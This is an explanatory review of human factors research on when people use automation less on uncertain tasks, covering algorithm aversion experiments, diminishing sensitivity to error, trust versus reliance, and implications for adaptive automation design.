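# When people use automation less on uncertain tasks, and what this means for adaptive automation

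## What automation use, task uncertainty and adaptive automation mean

Automation is the use of a machine to do work that a person used to do or could do. People can often choose whether to use it. A driver can switch on cruise control or work the pedals, and a pilot can engage the autopilot or fly by hand. Automation use is the share of cases, or of time, in which a person lets a machine do or decide something the person could do. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines and tools, have long studied what makes that share rise or fall, but they disagree about what happens when the task becomes more uncertain. The answer matters to engineers who build systems that change how much they do during the work, because such a system might step in just when its user would rather have control back.

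*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) describes a simulator at the US Army's aeromedical laboratory in which an aviator sits at a desk and does four jobs at once: tracking a target with a joystick, managing resources, handling communications and monitoring the aircraft's systems. The aviator can switch automation on or off for any of the four at any moment. Suppose the aviator automates the tracking, the picture then becomes unclear, and the aviator takes the joystick back. This may be wise, because the automation may be losing the target too, or it may be a mistake, because the automation may be tracking better than the aviator could with three other jobs waiting. An observer who knew only that the automation was switched off could not tell whether the decision was right.

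### Switching a machine on and following its advice

Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, distinguishes between discretionary and static automation. Discretionary automation is automation that a person can switch on or off, as when an aviator decides whether to use a machine. Static automation is always on, so the person chooses only whether to follow it. For example, a baggage screener whose scanner always runs and marks suspicious bags decides only whether to believe the marks.

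The screener can compare the machine's result for a particular bag with their own impression. The aviator has to decide before seeing what the machine will do over the next half minute, and so has to judge the machine in general. Most research concerns the static kind of decision, and Patton argues that its findings may not apply to the discretionary kind.

Studies of automation use define the same terms differently. In work on alarms, "compliance" means acting on an alert, and "reliance" means assuming nothing is wrong when there is no alert. In the Army study, "compliance" means switching the automation on after a prompt, "delegation" means switching it on without one, and "reliance" is the total time it stays on. All of these are forms of automation use, but "reliance" may refer to quite different behaviour in two papers that report it.

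### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

Parasuraman and Riley gave the field its standard terms in 1997. *Use* is voluntarily switching automation on or off, whether or not the choice is a good one. *Misuse* is over-reliance, which can lead people to monitor the automation poorly or make biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglect or under-use. They say it is commonly caused by false alarms, which often occur because designers set the alarm's threshold without considering how rare the dangerous event is. *Abuse* is when designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the effects on human performance, and leave the operator with whatever remains. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse.

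Over-use and under-use can only be judged against a standard of correct use. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) uses the standard of a rational decision maker, who relies on the aid when doing so maximises gains or minimises losses, and ignores it otherwise. Relying on the aid less than this is disuse, and relying on it more is misuse.

Suppose the aviator loses the target 5% of the time in clear air and 30% of the time in haze, while the machine loses it 10% of the time in clear air and 20% of the time in haze. If only tracking accuracy matters, the aviator should track by hand in clear air and use the machine in haze. Using the machine in clear air would be misuse, and tracking by hand in haze would be disuse. But if the machine lost the target 40% of the time in haze, tracking by hand there would be the right choice, even though neither the aviator's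 behaviour nor the haze had changed. A drop in automation use on an uncertain task is therefore not evidence of disuse until someone has measured how well the person and the machine each perform that task.

### Kinds of uncertainty, and what is only difficulty

Research on the experience of uncertainty often leaves the term undefined. Franssen, Verstegen and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological uncertainty in human experience and behavior*, reviewed 27 papers on the subject and found a definition in only eight, nearly all built on different earlier work. These definitions centred on two ideas, a lack of knowledge and an inability to predict. The reviewers combined them, defining psychological uncertainty as the experience of lacking knowledge about the past, present or future, so that a person cannot accurately predict outcomes or tell which of several possibilities is true, an experience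 that then shapes emotion and behaviour. None of the 27 papers came from human factors, so the definition comes from outside the study of automation. It is useful here mainly for its warning that making events less predictable in an experiment does not necessarily make people feel uncertain, because they can be wrongly sure of themselves.

For automation use it also matters where the uncertainty comes from.

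- **Outcome uncertainty** is unpredictability in the world that no forecaster, human or machine, can remove. The price of a share a year from now is an example.
- **Evidence uncertainty** is unclear information about a fact that is already settled. A blurred aerial photograph either shows a vehicle under the trees or does not, and a sharper photograph would decide the matter.
- **Machine uncertainty** is doubt about whether the automation is right. It may come from the machine's record, as with a detector that errs in three cases out of ten, or from a confidence figure that the machine displays beside its answer.

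Each of these affects the comparison between person and machine differently. Outcome uncertainty limits how well either can do, but the machine may still do better. Blur worsens the person's performance and may worsen the machine's, depending on its sensors and on how its builders trained or programmed it. Machine uncertainty can exist even when the task is clear, as when a calculator has a sticking key. There is no obvious reason why people should respond to all three in the same way.

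Task difficulty, meaning how badly people do a task unaided, can rise without any rise in uncertainty about the world or the evidence. Multiplying two six-digit numbers mentally is very difficult, even though the answer is fixed and everything needed to find it is given. Workload, in a definition that Patton adopts, is the ratio of the mental resources a task requires to those the person has available. It can be low when uncertainty is high, as in calling a coin toss, where nobody can predict the result but guessing takes no effort. Workload can also rise while the task stays the same, because a second task has become more demanding.

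*Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) also lists uncertainty separately from workload, complexity and variability. Complexity grows with the number of steps in a task, the dependencies among them and the changes that occur midway. Variability is how much the work differs from one occasion to the next.

Experiments often mix these things. Patton's illustration of workload, for example, compares driving on an empty highway in sunshine with driving on a foggy evening in heavy traffic. The second drive demands more attention, but the fog also hides the road, which is evidence uncertainty, and heavy traffic means more drivers whose next moves are hard to foresee. The fog might also give the driver reason to doubt the car's cameras. If drivers used lane-keeping automation less on that evening, any of these could be the cause.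 Ranes and colleagues note that earlier studies conflict on whether demanding tasks make people engage automation or disengage it, and some of that conflict may arise because researchers use "difficulty" to describe different changes.

### Levels of automation, and who changes them

Automation usually comes in levels, defined by how much of a task the machine does. The best-known scale, which Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978, has ten levels, from fully manual to fully automatic. A shorter version, applied here to the tracking task, is enough to follow the argument.

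| Level | What the machine does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Nothing | Finds and follows the target |
| Information | Highlights possible targets | Chooses one and follows it |
| Recommendation | Proposes a target and a path | Decides, then steers |
| Action with approval | Steers once the person agrees | Approves or refuses |
| Action unless vetoed | Steers, and announces it beforehand | Can stop it |
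| Full automation | Steers without asking | Watches, or does other work |

Irons and colleagues point out that a level on the scale describes how the work is divided but not how the person and the machine interact. A single number also doesn't show which part of the work the machine has taken over. Gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting are separate stages, and a system may automate one heavily and another barely.

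Designers traditionally fixed the level of automation in advance. *Calibrating adaptable automation to individuals (2019)* traces that fixed division of labour to the time-and-motion methods of early manufacturing. Alternatively, the level can change during the task. In adaptable automation, which some authors call adjustable, the person changes the level. Patton's example is a navigation system that the driver can set either to give turn-by-turn directions or only to warn of traffic jams. Discretionary automation is the simplest adaptable kind, with one level that the person turns on or off. In adaptive automation, the system changes the level.

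An adaptive system needs a trigger. *Adaptive Automation* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020), a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes several kinds. The system may respond to the operator's condition, such as fatigue or high workload, which it has to infer from measurements like heart activity. It may also respond to the operator's performance, such as a score falling below a set value, to a change in the plant or aircraft, to a particular event, or to a combination of these. Designers must also choose a threshold. If the trigger is a performance score that hovers around the set value, the automation could switch in and out every few seconds, distracting the operator and disrupting the work it was supposed to support.

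O'Hara and Higgins call automation "adaptive" whether the operator or the system changes its level, and treat an operator's command as one more trigger. Other authors use the word only for changes that the system makes without a request. The narrower meaning is more useful here because it distinguishes changes by who decides on them. Setting the level is extra work for an operator who may already be busy, but a change made by the system can disorient the operator.

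A real system can combine adaptable and adaptive automation. In the Army simulator, the aviator can start the automation without being prompted, which makes it adaptable. The system also prompts the aviator to use automation when performance drops below a threshold, but the aviator can accept or ignore the prompt. The software also allows forced handovers, in which the aviator has no choice.

### Measuring use

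Researchers commonly measure automation use in three ways. When a task is split into separate trials, they count the share of trials on which the person used the automation. When the task is continuous, they record the share of time the automation was engaged. When the automation has several levels, they record which one the person chose.

The number of activations and the time engaged can rank the same people differently. Suppose that in a five-minute session one aviator switches the tracker on ten times for three seconds each, and another switches it on once for four minutes. The first activated it ten times as often but used it for only 10% of the session, compared with 80% for the second. With static automation, a person's agreement with the machine's advice can overstate the machine's influence, because the person may have reached the same answer alone.

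*Trust in automation*, an influential 2004 review by Lee and See, explains why trust and use should not be treated as interchangeable, as researchers have often done. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that the automation will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person stands to lose something, whereas use is behaviour. In the scheme that Lee and See adopt, beliefs about the machine shape trust, trust shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust the automation fully but have no time to engage it, or may find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. An overloaded operator may also rely on a machine they distrust because the work would otherwise not get done.

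Self-confidence, a person's belief in their own ability to do the task unaided, also affects whether they use automation, because someone may trust a machine but have more confidence in themselves. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed the published correlations and found that people who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more. Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, found that questionnaires called trust scales can measure distinct attitudes. Lower reported trust on an uncertain task is therefore not enough to show that people use the automation less.

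There are three views on how uncertainty affects the use of automation. The first is that people rely on their own judgment when outcomes are hard to predict, because each further unit of error bothers them less than the one before, and they will accept a worse average result for a better chance of being almost exactly right. The second, opposing view is that people use automation more on uncertain tasks because they doubt their own answers and want help. The third is that use depends on how far a person's trust in the machine exceeds their confidence in themselves, and that the task affects use only by changing that trust or confidence.

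## The view that uncertain outcomes make people prefer their own judgment

The most developed argument that people use automation less as uncertainty rises comes from forecasting experiments, which involve outcome uncertainty. Participants predict a number, such as a student's exam score, and choose whether their pay will depend on their own predictions or a statistical model's.

### Algorithm aversion

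The experiments grew out of an earlier, more general finding in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey used that phrase for people's tendency to choose a human forecaster over a more accurate algorithm, and they counted any formula or rule that turns data into a forecast as an algorithm. In the first of their five studies, 361 participants acted as business school admissions officers. They read the application details of real former students and predicted each student's rank in the class. In a practice stage, some participants watched a model make 15 forecasts and saw the true answer after each. Others made 15 forecasts of their own with the same feedback, saw both sets, or skipped the practice. Everyone then chose once, for all of the next ten students, whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own.

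The model outperformed the human forecasters in all five studies. Yet participants who had watched it make forecasts were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even when they had also watched it beat the human. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute this to people losing confidence in the model faster than in a human who made the same mistake. They suggest that a driver whose own detour adds 20 minutes to the trip to work will usually dismiss the mistake, but may give up on a satellite navigation system that chose the same detour.

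That design did not vary how predictable the tasks were, so the 2015 result does not show an effect of uncertainty. It does suggest one, because users will see even an excellent model make more errors when outcomes are less predictable.

### The best possible algorithm in an unpredictable domain

Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) tested the effect of uncertainty in nine studies with 4,820 participants, reported in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains Because They Have Diminishing Sensitivity*. Participants chose between their own predictions and an algorithm's on forecasting tasks that differed in how predictable the outcome was. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *A Cloudy Future*, an equation determined some outcomes, and some were random.

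According to an account of the work by Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, the algorithm always followed the best possible forecasting strategy. People often have a good reason to use a machine less on uncertain tasks, because it is poorly designed for them, but that reason did not apply here. As uncertainty rose, the algorithm became less likely to make a perfect forecast, but so did every other forecaster. Participants nevertheless became more likely to choose their own predictions.

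They did so even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average, because they believed their own predictions were more likely to be perfect. In Dietvorst's words, human forecasters are "a little worse on average, but they could do anything".

Other studies in the set removed the participant's own judgment from the choice. Participants compared two models with the same average performance and preferred the one with the better chance of a perfect or near-perfect forecast, although it was also more likely to be far off. In another experiment, they were willing to pay more to upgrade to a model with better odds of a perfect forecast than to other models with the same average performance and expected earnings. Neither pride in one's own skill nor a wish to stay in control can explain a preference between two models, so these comparisons are good evidence that people like variance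 in a forecaster. They do not by themselves show that uncertainty lowers use. That claim depends on the studies that changed how predictable the task was.

Dietvorst and Bharti conclude that people may go on rejecting algorithms in inherently unpredictable domains, such as investing and medicine, however good the technology becomes. Better technology would solve the problem if people were rejecting algorithms for not yet being good enough, but even the best possible algorithm will make some errors in these domains.

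### How a worse forecaster can look better

The proposed cause is diminishing sensitivity to error, the tendency to mind each further unit of error less than the one before. Dietvorst (2025), in *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*, sets it out mathematically. Let *e* be the size of an error, meaning the distance between the prediction and what happened. A penalty function P(*e*) gives how bad an error of that size is for the person, and p(*e*) is how likely the person thinks it is. The person prefers whichever prediction has the lowest expected penalty:

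expected penalty = Σ P(*e*) × p(*e*), added up over all possible errors

The argument depends on the shape of P. Dietvorst uses P(*e*) = *e*^α as an illustration, without claiming that people's penalties follow it exactly. When α is 2, the penalty is squared error, which statisticians commonly minimise when they build models, and an error of ten counts a hundred times as much as an error of one. When α is 1, every unit of error adds the same penalty. When α is between 0 and 1, the curve is concave. It rises steeply at first and then flattens, so going from perfect to off by one adds more to the penalty than going from off by ten to off by eleven. As α approaches 0, the size of an error stops mattering, and only being exactly right avoids the penalty.

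Dietvorst applies the formula to single predictions, but it can also compare two forecasters. In this hypothetical example, the penalty is the square root of the error (α = ½). The machine is consistent, while the person expects to be exactly right three times in ten and far off the rest of the time.

| Domain | Forecaster | Possible errors | Average error | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
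| Predictable | Machine | Always 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Predictable | Person | 0 (chance 0.3) or 4 (chance 0.7) | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Unpredictable | Machine | Always 9 | 9 | 3.0 |
| Unpredictable | Person | 0 (chance 0.3) or 16 (chance 0.7) | 11.2 | 2.8 |

The machine has the lower penalty in the predictable domain. In the unpredictable domain, the person's penalty is 0.7 × √16 = 2.8 and the machine's is √9 = 3.0, although the machine's average error is still smaller. The person correctly judges which forecaster is more accurate on average, but gives up some of that accuracy for a chance of being exactly right.

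The result depends on how sharply the curve bends. With the errors in the table, a person switches from the machine's forecast to their own only if α is between about 0.26 and 0.62. With a lower α, they would choose their own forecast in both domains, and with a higher α, the machine's.

This preference also depends on how accurate people believe they are. The person in the example expects to be exactly right 30% of the time in both domains, although real unpredictability would reduce that chance too. If they lowered it below 25% in the unpredictable domain, while still expecting to miss by 16 the rest of the time, the machine would have the lower penalty there as well. Larger errors alone would not make the person prefer their own judgment either. If every error in the predictable domain were nine times larger, the machine would miss by 9 and the person by 0 or 36, giving penalties of 3.0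 and 4.2, so the machine would still be preferred. Diminishing sensitivity explains why someone would accept a worse average for a chance of being exactly right, but the person must also think that their own chance is better than the machine's. Chicago Booth's account suggests that many of the participants thought so.

### Whether people weigh errors this way

Dietvorst tested for diminishing sensitivity in 16 studies, nine of them on the predictions that people make or prefer. In one, about 250 participants read about a flower with five petals, any number of which might have spots. They saw the results for 35 flowers, in which the average number of spotted petals was 3.2, the median was 4 and the most common result was 5, and then predicted the next flower. 68% gave an answer within half a petal of 5, although 3.2 would minimise squared error and 4 would suit someone who minds every unit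 of error equally. When other participants chose among three models that predicted these values, 61% took the model that predicted 5, 26% the median and 13% the average. Confusion is unlikely to explain this, because in two of the studies participants who scored higher on a short numeracy test were more likely to predict the most common value.

In two studies, participants rated their reactions to errors directly. They used a nine-point scale to say how happy they would be with a prediction about the flower that was off by zero to five petals. Average happiness fell by 2.30 points between a perfect prediction and one that was off by one petal, and by at most 0.95 points for each further petal. When the prediction was a bet on the roll of a die, happiness fell by 5.25 points for the first unit of error and by at most 0.20 for each later unit. A bet in a dice game either wins or loses, so a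 near miss is worth little, and people seem to judge errors by the standards of the particular activity.

Dietvorst suggests several reasons for the pattern but does not choose among them. People may find it hard to feel the difference between missing by 20 and missing by 22. They may remember a forecaster's record only roughly, as right, nearly right or wrong. They may also care about beating other people, and a forecast with a large error is unlikely to win a contest, however large the error is.

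The remaining five studies paid participants according to the performance of a forecaster they had chosen. In the first two, 87% preferred the model that Dietvorst had built with diminishing sensitivity to one that minimised squared error, and in the second the bonus favoured the other model. However, the preferred model also had the smaller average error in both studies (1.0 against about 1.8 in the first), so a person who minded every unit of error equally would also have chosen it. The results count against the idea that people minimise squared error, but they do not specifically support a concave penalty.

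Another study found a limit to people's preference for models that are sometimes perfect. One model was exactly right in two trials out of ten, off by four in four trials and off by eight in the other four. The other model was off by one in every trial. Dietvorst set the bonuses so that both models earned participants the same amount on average, and 92% of participants chose the model that was always off by one. Only someone with α below 0.128 would have preferred the model that was sometimes exactly right.

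That figure is hard to reconcile with the flower study, in which predicting 5 requires α below about 0.22. If the same curve held in both, most people's α would have to fall in the narrow range between 0.13 and 0.22. More probably, the curve changes with the task, or some participants in the flower study thought a request for a prediction meant the most likely result, a possibility that Dietvorst raises. Either way, an α from one experiment is not a sound basis for predicting when an operator will switch off a machine.

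In the study most relevant to automation use, 501 participants predicted the output of an imaginary "number machine", which combined three input numbers by a fixed rule and then added or subtracted one at random. Half the participants were given a model that left out the random part, so it was always off by one. The other half were given a model that also added or subtracted one at random, so it was exactly right half the time and off by two the rest. Both models had an average error of 1.0 and earned the same average bonus. After 20 practice predictions, in which they saw the model's answers and the correct ones, participants chose whether the model's prediction or their own would count in one more round.

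Only 36% chose the model that was always off by one, compared with 51% for the model that was sometimes perfect. Both models had the same average error, so the 15-point difference comes from the pattern of errors alone and is good evidence for diminishing sensitivity in a choice between person and machine. However, participants' own practice predictions were off by 1.77 on average, and only 11 of the 501 did better than the model. Nearly half of those offered the sometimes-perfect model still turned it down, so something besides the pattern of errors probably deterred them. The study also did not vary how uncertain the task was, because both groups faced the same random element. The claim that people use machines less in unpredictable domains therefore still depends on the 2020 experiments.

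### Letting people change the forecast

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found a remedy in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), part of the same line of research. They asked 288 participants in a university laboratory to predict how 20 real high-school students had ranked on a mathematics test, using nine facts about each student. The participants learned that a statistical model had the same facts and was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. They could earn up to $5 for accurate predictions.

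One group of participants had to choose between using only the model's forecasts and using only their own, and 32% chose the model. In a second group, participants who chose the model could change each of its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, and 76% of the group chose the model. In a third group, those who chose the model could change 10 of its 20 forecasts by any amount, and 73% of the group chose the model. A fourth group didn't have to choose beforehand. They saw the model's forecasts and could use them however they liked.

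Participants generally changed the model's forecasts less than they were allowed to. Those who could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles moved it by 4.7 on average, and only 39% of those who could overrule ten forecasts overruled all ten. All three groups with some freedom made more accurate forecasts and earned more than the group with the all-or-nothing choice. People's adjustments often make a good model's forecasts slightly worse, but in this experiment that loss was smaller than the gain from more people using the model.

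In a further study, the amount of adjustment allowed made no difference to how many people chose the model. This is evidence against diminishing sensitivity as the explanation, because if people were attracted by the chance to nudge a nearly right forecast onto the exact answer, more room for adjustment should attract more of them. Dietvorst and colleagues propose instead that people dislike being unable to step in when they suspect the model is wrong. If so, the success of adjustable forecasts is evidence that a wish for control keeps people away from algorithms, separately from how they weigh errors. The experiment used only one forecasting task, so it cannot show whether adjustment helps more when outcomes are less predictable.

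The effect also appeared in a second task. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, had 280 online participants predict how many bicycles people would hire in a given hour from the weather, the time and the type of day. The model was off by about 80 bicycles, and average demand was 190. When participants could not change its forecasts, 51.1% chose to use it. When they could change each forecast by up to 50 bicycles, 73.9% chose it. Average error was 128 bicycles among people who could not change the forecasts, 110 among those allowed limited changes, and 100 among those who could use the forecasts freely.

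Bohlen and colleagues also tested whether understanding the model would have the same effect as control over it. Half the participants saw charts of how each factor, such as temperature, changed the model's forecast. Of these, 63.9% chose the model, compared with 60.2% of those who saw no charts, a difference that could be due to chance. Their errors were also slightly smaller, but that difference could be due to chance too. The researchers calculate that they would have needed 1,289 participants to detect an effect this small on accuracy. They also found that 68 people beat the model, and 67 of them had seen its predictions while making their own, which suggests that at least some users improved the model's forecasts by changing them.

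### Other explanations of the same pattern

A person could use an algorithm less in an unpredictable domain without having a concave penalty function. In a further experiment that Chicago Booth describes, participants believed that an algorithm would outperform them but stuck with human forecasts when they also learned that it usually missed their performance goal. Dietvorst interprets this to mean that people treat their own judgment as the default and ask whether the algorithm is good enough, when they should ask whether it is better than they are. People who do this would also use algorithms less when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a manager wants sales forecasts within 5% of the truth. A good algorithm meets that goal in a stable market, but even the best one misses it in a volatile market. The manager then rejects the algorithm in favor of their own forecasts, which miss the goal more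 often, because they never held those forecasts to the same standard.

*Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) offers another explanation, an economic model in which people can override an algorithm without misjudging its accuracy. A worker receives an algorithm's forecast, has some information of their own, and wants to appear skilled. Skilled workers report their own information, so a less skilled worker who always repeats the algorithm's forecast looks unskilled. Less skilled workers therefore sometimes override the algorithm even when it is more accurate than they are. They do this more often as the algorithm becomes more uncertain, partly because they lose less accuracy by rejecting a less accurate forecast. The model might well describe an analyst whose manager reads every forecast, but it is a poor explanation of Dietvorst's online experiments, where participants choosing how to earn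 a small bonus have little reputation to protect.

### Evidence that does not fit

One survey seems to contradict diminishing sensitivity but is hard to interpret. *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring and recidivism* (Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner, 2021) reports a survey of a representative sample of 3,086 people in Germany about algorithms that judge, for instance, whether a borrower will default or an offender will reoffend. Respondents expected roughly 20 to 30 wrong decisions per hundred and would accept only five to seven. The paper reports no sign of diminishing sensitivity, but it also describes acceptance rising more and more slowly as people expect more errors, which looks similar to diminishing sensitivity.

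The survey counted errors and did not measure their size, but diminishing sensitivity applies only to tasks with degrees of error, such as estimating a quantity or holding a position. A yes-or-no decision is either right or wrong, so the curve of the penalty function makes no difference. If a wrong yes and a wrong no are equally bad, a person who minimises expected penalty will rely on either themselves or the automation, whichever is wrong less often. Diminishing sensitivity therefore gives a baggage screener no reason to ignore a more accurate scanner on a busy or confusing day, unless the screener wrongly believes they are more accurate.

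One experiment challenges this view more directly, because participants used an AI system's recommendations more often when demand was more uncertain. In *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024), Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues had participants run an imaginary bread shop and decide each day how many loaves to order. Daily demand varied between 450 and 550 loaves for some participants and between 50 and 950 for others, and none of them knew the range in advance. For 30 rounds, most participants entered an order, saw the system's recommendation, and then chose between the two. They chose the recommendation in 48.3% of rounds when demand was highly uncertain and in 37.5% when it was less uncertain, the reverse of what Dietvorst and Bharti found.

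Several features of the task may explain the reversal. Participants saw each recommendation before deciding, whereas those in the adjustable-forecast and number-machine experiments had to commit beforehand. Following the system would also have raised the average participant's profit by 27% under high uncertainty, but by only 3% under low uncertainty. Finally, the most profitable order is not a forecast of the next day's demand, so no recommendation could be "right" in the way an exam-score prediction can.

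The result also changed over the rounds. In the trend that Altintas and colleagues fitted, people facing uncertain demand began about 27 percentage points more likely to take the advice than people in the stable market. That lead shrank by 1.1 points a round and was gone after about 25 rounds. The uncertain-demand group also finished with less trust in the system, rating it 3.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.8 in the stable market. The researchers suspect that participants judged each recommendation by how close it came to that day's demand, which the system was not designed to match. If so, experience moved these participants in the direction that Dietvorst and Bharti would expect, although they started out more likely to take the advice. A straight-line trend over 30 rounds cannot show whether their use would have continued to fall below the other group's.

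### From single forecasts to continuous control

In the number-machine study, as in the student forecasts, participants decided whether to use the model before seeing its prediction for the case that counted. They had to judge the model in general, like the aviator who decides whether to hand over the tracking task. Although operating a machine is different from making a forecast, this makes the experiments closer to discretionary automation than many studies of advice are.

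In other respects, the forecasting experiments are less like an aviator's work. The number-machine study required participants to make their own prediction whichever option they chose, so using the model saved no work. In the student forecasts, participants who handed everything to the model also had to make their own predictions. An aviator with three other jobs to do has much less attention for them when tracking by hand, and might accept the automation even while disliking its errors. Making a task less predictable often makes it more demanding too, which would make automation more attractive, but the forecasting experiments don't capture this effect.

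Dietvorst warns that people may weigh errors differently when they consider many predictions together, and in the constructed example this could reverse the person's preference. In the unpredictable domain, the person preferred their own forecast because its expected penalty was 2.8, compared with 3.0 for the machine's. If they instead judge forecasts in pairs, by the average error of each pair, they have a 9% chance of two perfect forecasts, a 42% chance of one perfect forecast and one miss (an average error of 8), and a 49% chance of two misses. Their expected penalty rises to about 3.15 while the machine's stays at 3.0, so they would now prefer the machine. The margins in this example are narrow, but in general, the longer the period over which people judge performance, the less a lucky hit can make up for a worse average.

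A tracking task produces a new error many times a second. The brief satisfaction of being exactly on target could still lead an aviator to prefer manual control if the aviator feels each moment separately, but it should not if the aviator looks at the score for the whole session. The forecasting experiments do not show which of the two people do when they control something continuously.

Large errors also have different consequences in driving than in pure prediction. Dietvorst concentrates on what he calls pure predictions, where an error has no consequence beyond being wrong, and cautions that material consequences may override the pattern. A forecast that is off by 16 may feel about as bad as one that is off by 9. A car that drifts 9 or 16 centimetres from the centre of its lane is safe, but at some greater distance a few more centimetres put it into a wall. A driver who understood this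 would mind large errors more than small ones and would have reason to prefer the consistent machine.

Finally, participants in the student-forecast experiment chose once for all 20 students, and those with the all-or-nothing choice could not intervene when a forecast looked wrong. The share of people who chose the model more than doubled when they could adjust its forecasts, even by a limited amount. A pilot who can take back the joystick at any moment already has a similar option.

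## The view that uncertain tasks make people use automation more

One view is that people use automation more on uncertain tasks because they lose confidence in their own answer faster than in the machine's. Being unsure is an ordinary reason to ask for help. A driver who has little use for a navigation system on the way home will probably switch it on in an unfamiliar city. The forecasting experiments suggest instead that people keep to their own judgment when outcomes are hard to predict.

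Using automation more when a task is uncertain can be sensible. Suppose a baggage screener has to decide whether a bag contains a knife, and can consult a scanner that is right 85% of the time. Assume that a missed knife and a false alarm are equally bad, and that the scanner's errors are independent of the screener's. If the screener is already 95% sure that the bag is safe, the odds that it is safe are 19 to 1. A warning is about 5.7 times as likely when there is a knife as when there isn't (85 ÷ 15), so it cuts those odds to about 3.4 to 1. The screener should still pass the bag, so consulting the scanner could not have changed the decision. If the screener is only 55% sure, a warning turns odds of 1.2 to 1 in favour of "safe" into 4.6 to 1 in favour of "knife". This screener should follow the scanner's result either way, which raises the chance of a correct decision from 55% to 85%.

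Under these assumptions, asking is worthwhile only when the screener's confidence is below the scanner's accuracy. A confusing bag therefore gives the screener a reason to ask, provided that it doesn't lower the scanner's accuracy just as much. If the clutter that brought the screener down to 55% also brought the scanner down to 50%, the scanner's verdict would be no better than chance. Much of the evidence for this view comes from experiments in which the task became harder for the person but the machine's accuracy stayed the same.

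### Asking for help when the evidence is unclear

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in *Selective Access to Decision Support as a Function of Event Uncertainty* (Ben Yaakov, McCarley and Meyer, 2025). Participants judged which category a sensory stimulus belonged to, and on every trial they chose whether to request a decision aid. The information in the stimulus was sometimes clear and sometimes highly uncertain, and the aid's ability to tell the categories apart also varied.

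The aid came in three display formats. The "separated-binary" format named one of the two categories, apart from the stimulus. The "separated-likelihood" format was also apart from the stimulus, but showed how likely each category was. The "integrated-likelihood" format combined the same kind of likelihood information with the stimulus in a single display.

Participants asked for the aid more often when the stimulus was highly uncertain, when the aid was more sensitive, and when its cue was integrated with the stimulus. In an earlier conference report with the same title, Ben-Yaakov, McCarley and Meyer (2023) describe an online experiment with 171 participants and the same three kinds of display. Those participants also sought additional information more often when events were uncertain.

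The display format affected how well people did with the aid as well as how often they asked for it. Performance in such tasks is usually expressed as sensitivity, a measure of how well someone tells the categories apart, whatever their general leaning towards one answer. A standard version is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts each rate into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A screener who stops 84% of the bags with knives and 16% of the harmless ones has a d′ of about 2. One who stops 84% of both kinds has a d′ of zero, despite finding just as many knives.

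Sensitivity was highest with the integrated display. The separated-likelihood format carried more information than the plain verdict, but participants requested it less often, and their sensitivity was lower as a result. Ben Yaakov and colleagues therefore recommend a plain verdict wherever designers cannot build the aid's output into the stimulus display. An uncertain person may want help but not request it if it takes effort to interpret. *Choose and Use*, a paper on how people select information sources, similarly argues that extra information often has drawbacks and that combining several sources can complicate the decision.

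*No effect of cue format on automation dependence* (2019) reports that people performed about equally well however a signal-detection aid presented its cues, and made poor use of the cues in every format. Their performance matched some of the least efficient statistical models of how two decision makers could combine their judgments. Perhaps format affects whether people ask for an aid more than how they use its answer.

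The selective access experiment has two strengths for studying automation use. It varied evidence uncertainty, whereas many other studies varied only difficulty, and participants decided whether to use the aid before they saw its answer, as an operator does with discretionary automation. However, participants who requested the aid's cue could still classify the stimulus as they liked.

### Planning a trip for today or for two weeks' time

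Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju (2024), in *Dealing with Uncertainty*, studied AI advice on choosing a travel route. Their 258 online participants each planned three trips, trying to minimise both time and cost. They first picked a route alone, then saw the AI's suggestion with an explanation and could change their choice. Each correct answer earned a £0.20 bonus.

In half the conditions, the trip started immediately and participants saw exact figures for things such as traffic. In the others, the trip was two weeks away and they saw ranges, estimates and probabilities. This mixes outcome uncertainty with incomplete information about the present problem. The researchers also varied complexity by giving participants four, eight or twelve features of the trip to consider. In every condition, the AI suggested the right route for two of each participant's three trips.

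| Average result | Trip now | Trip in two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Final choice matched the AI's | 60% | 54% |
| Switched to the AI's route after first disagreeing | 22% | 31% |
| Switched when the AI was right and they had been wrong | 27% | 38% |
| Final choice correct | 72% | 60% |
| Final choice correct after first disagreeing | 56% | 45% |

Salimzadeh and colleagues conclude that people relied more on the AI when the trip was uncertain, and the switching figures support this. Final agreement with the AI fell, but the two results are compatible because participants planning a future trip disagreed with the AI more often at first. If everyone who initially agreed kept their choice, the averages imply initial disagreement on roughly half of the immediate trips and two-thirds of the future ones. The AI would then have changed the participant's answer in about 11% of immediate trips and 21%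 of future trips. Switching is the better measure of the AI's influence, and looking only at agreement would have led to the opposite conclusion.

People also switched to the AI's route more often when trips were more complex. They switched in 18% of disagreements with four features, 26% with eight and 34% with twelve, while their final choices were correct 79%, 58% and 61% of the time, respectively. However, complexity and uncertainty were not fully separate, because the more complex trips had more features that change with time, such as weather and traffic.

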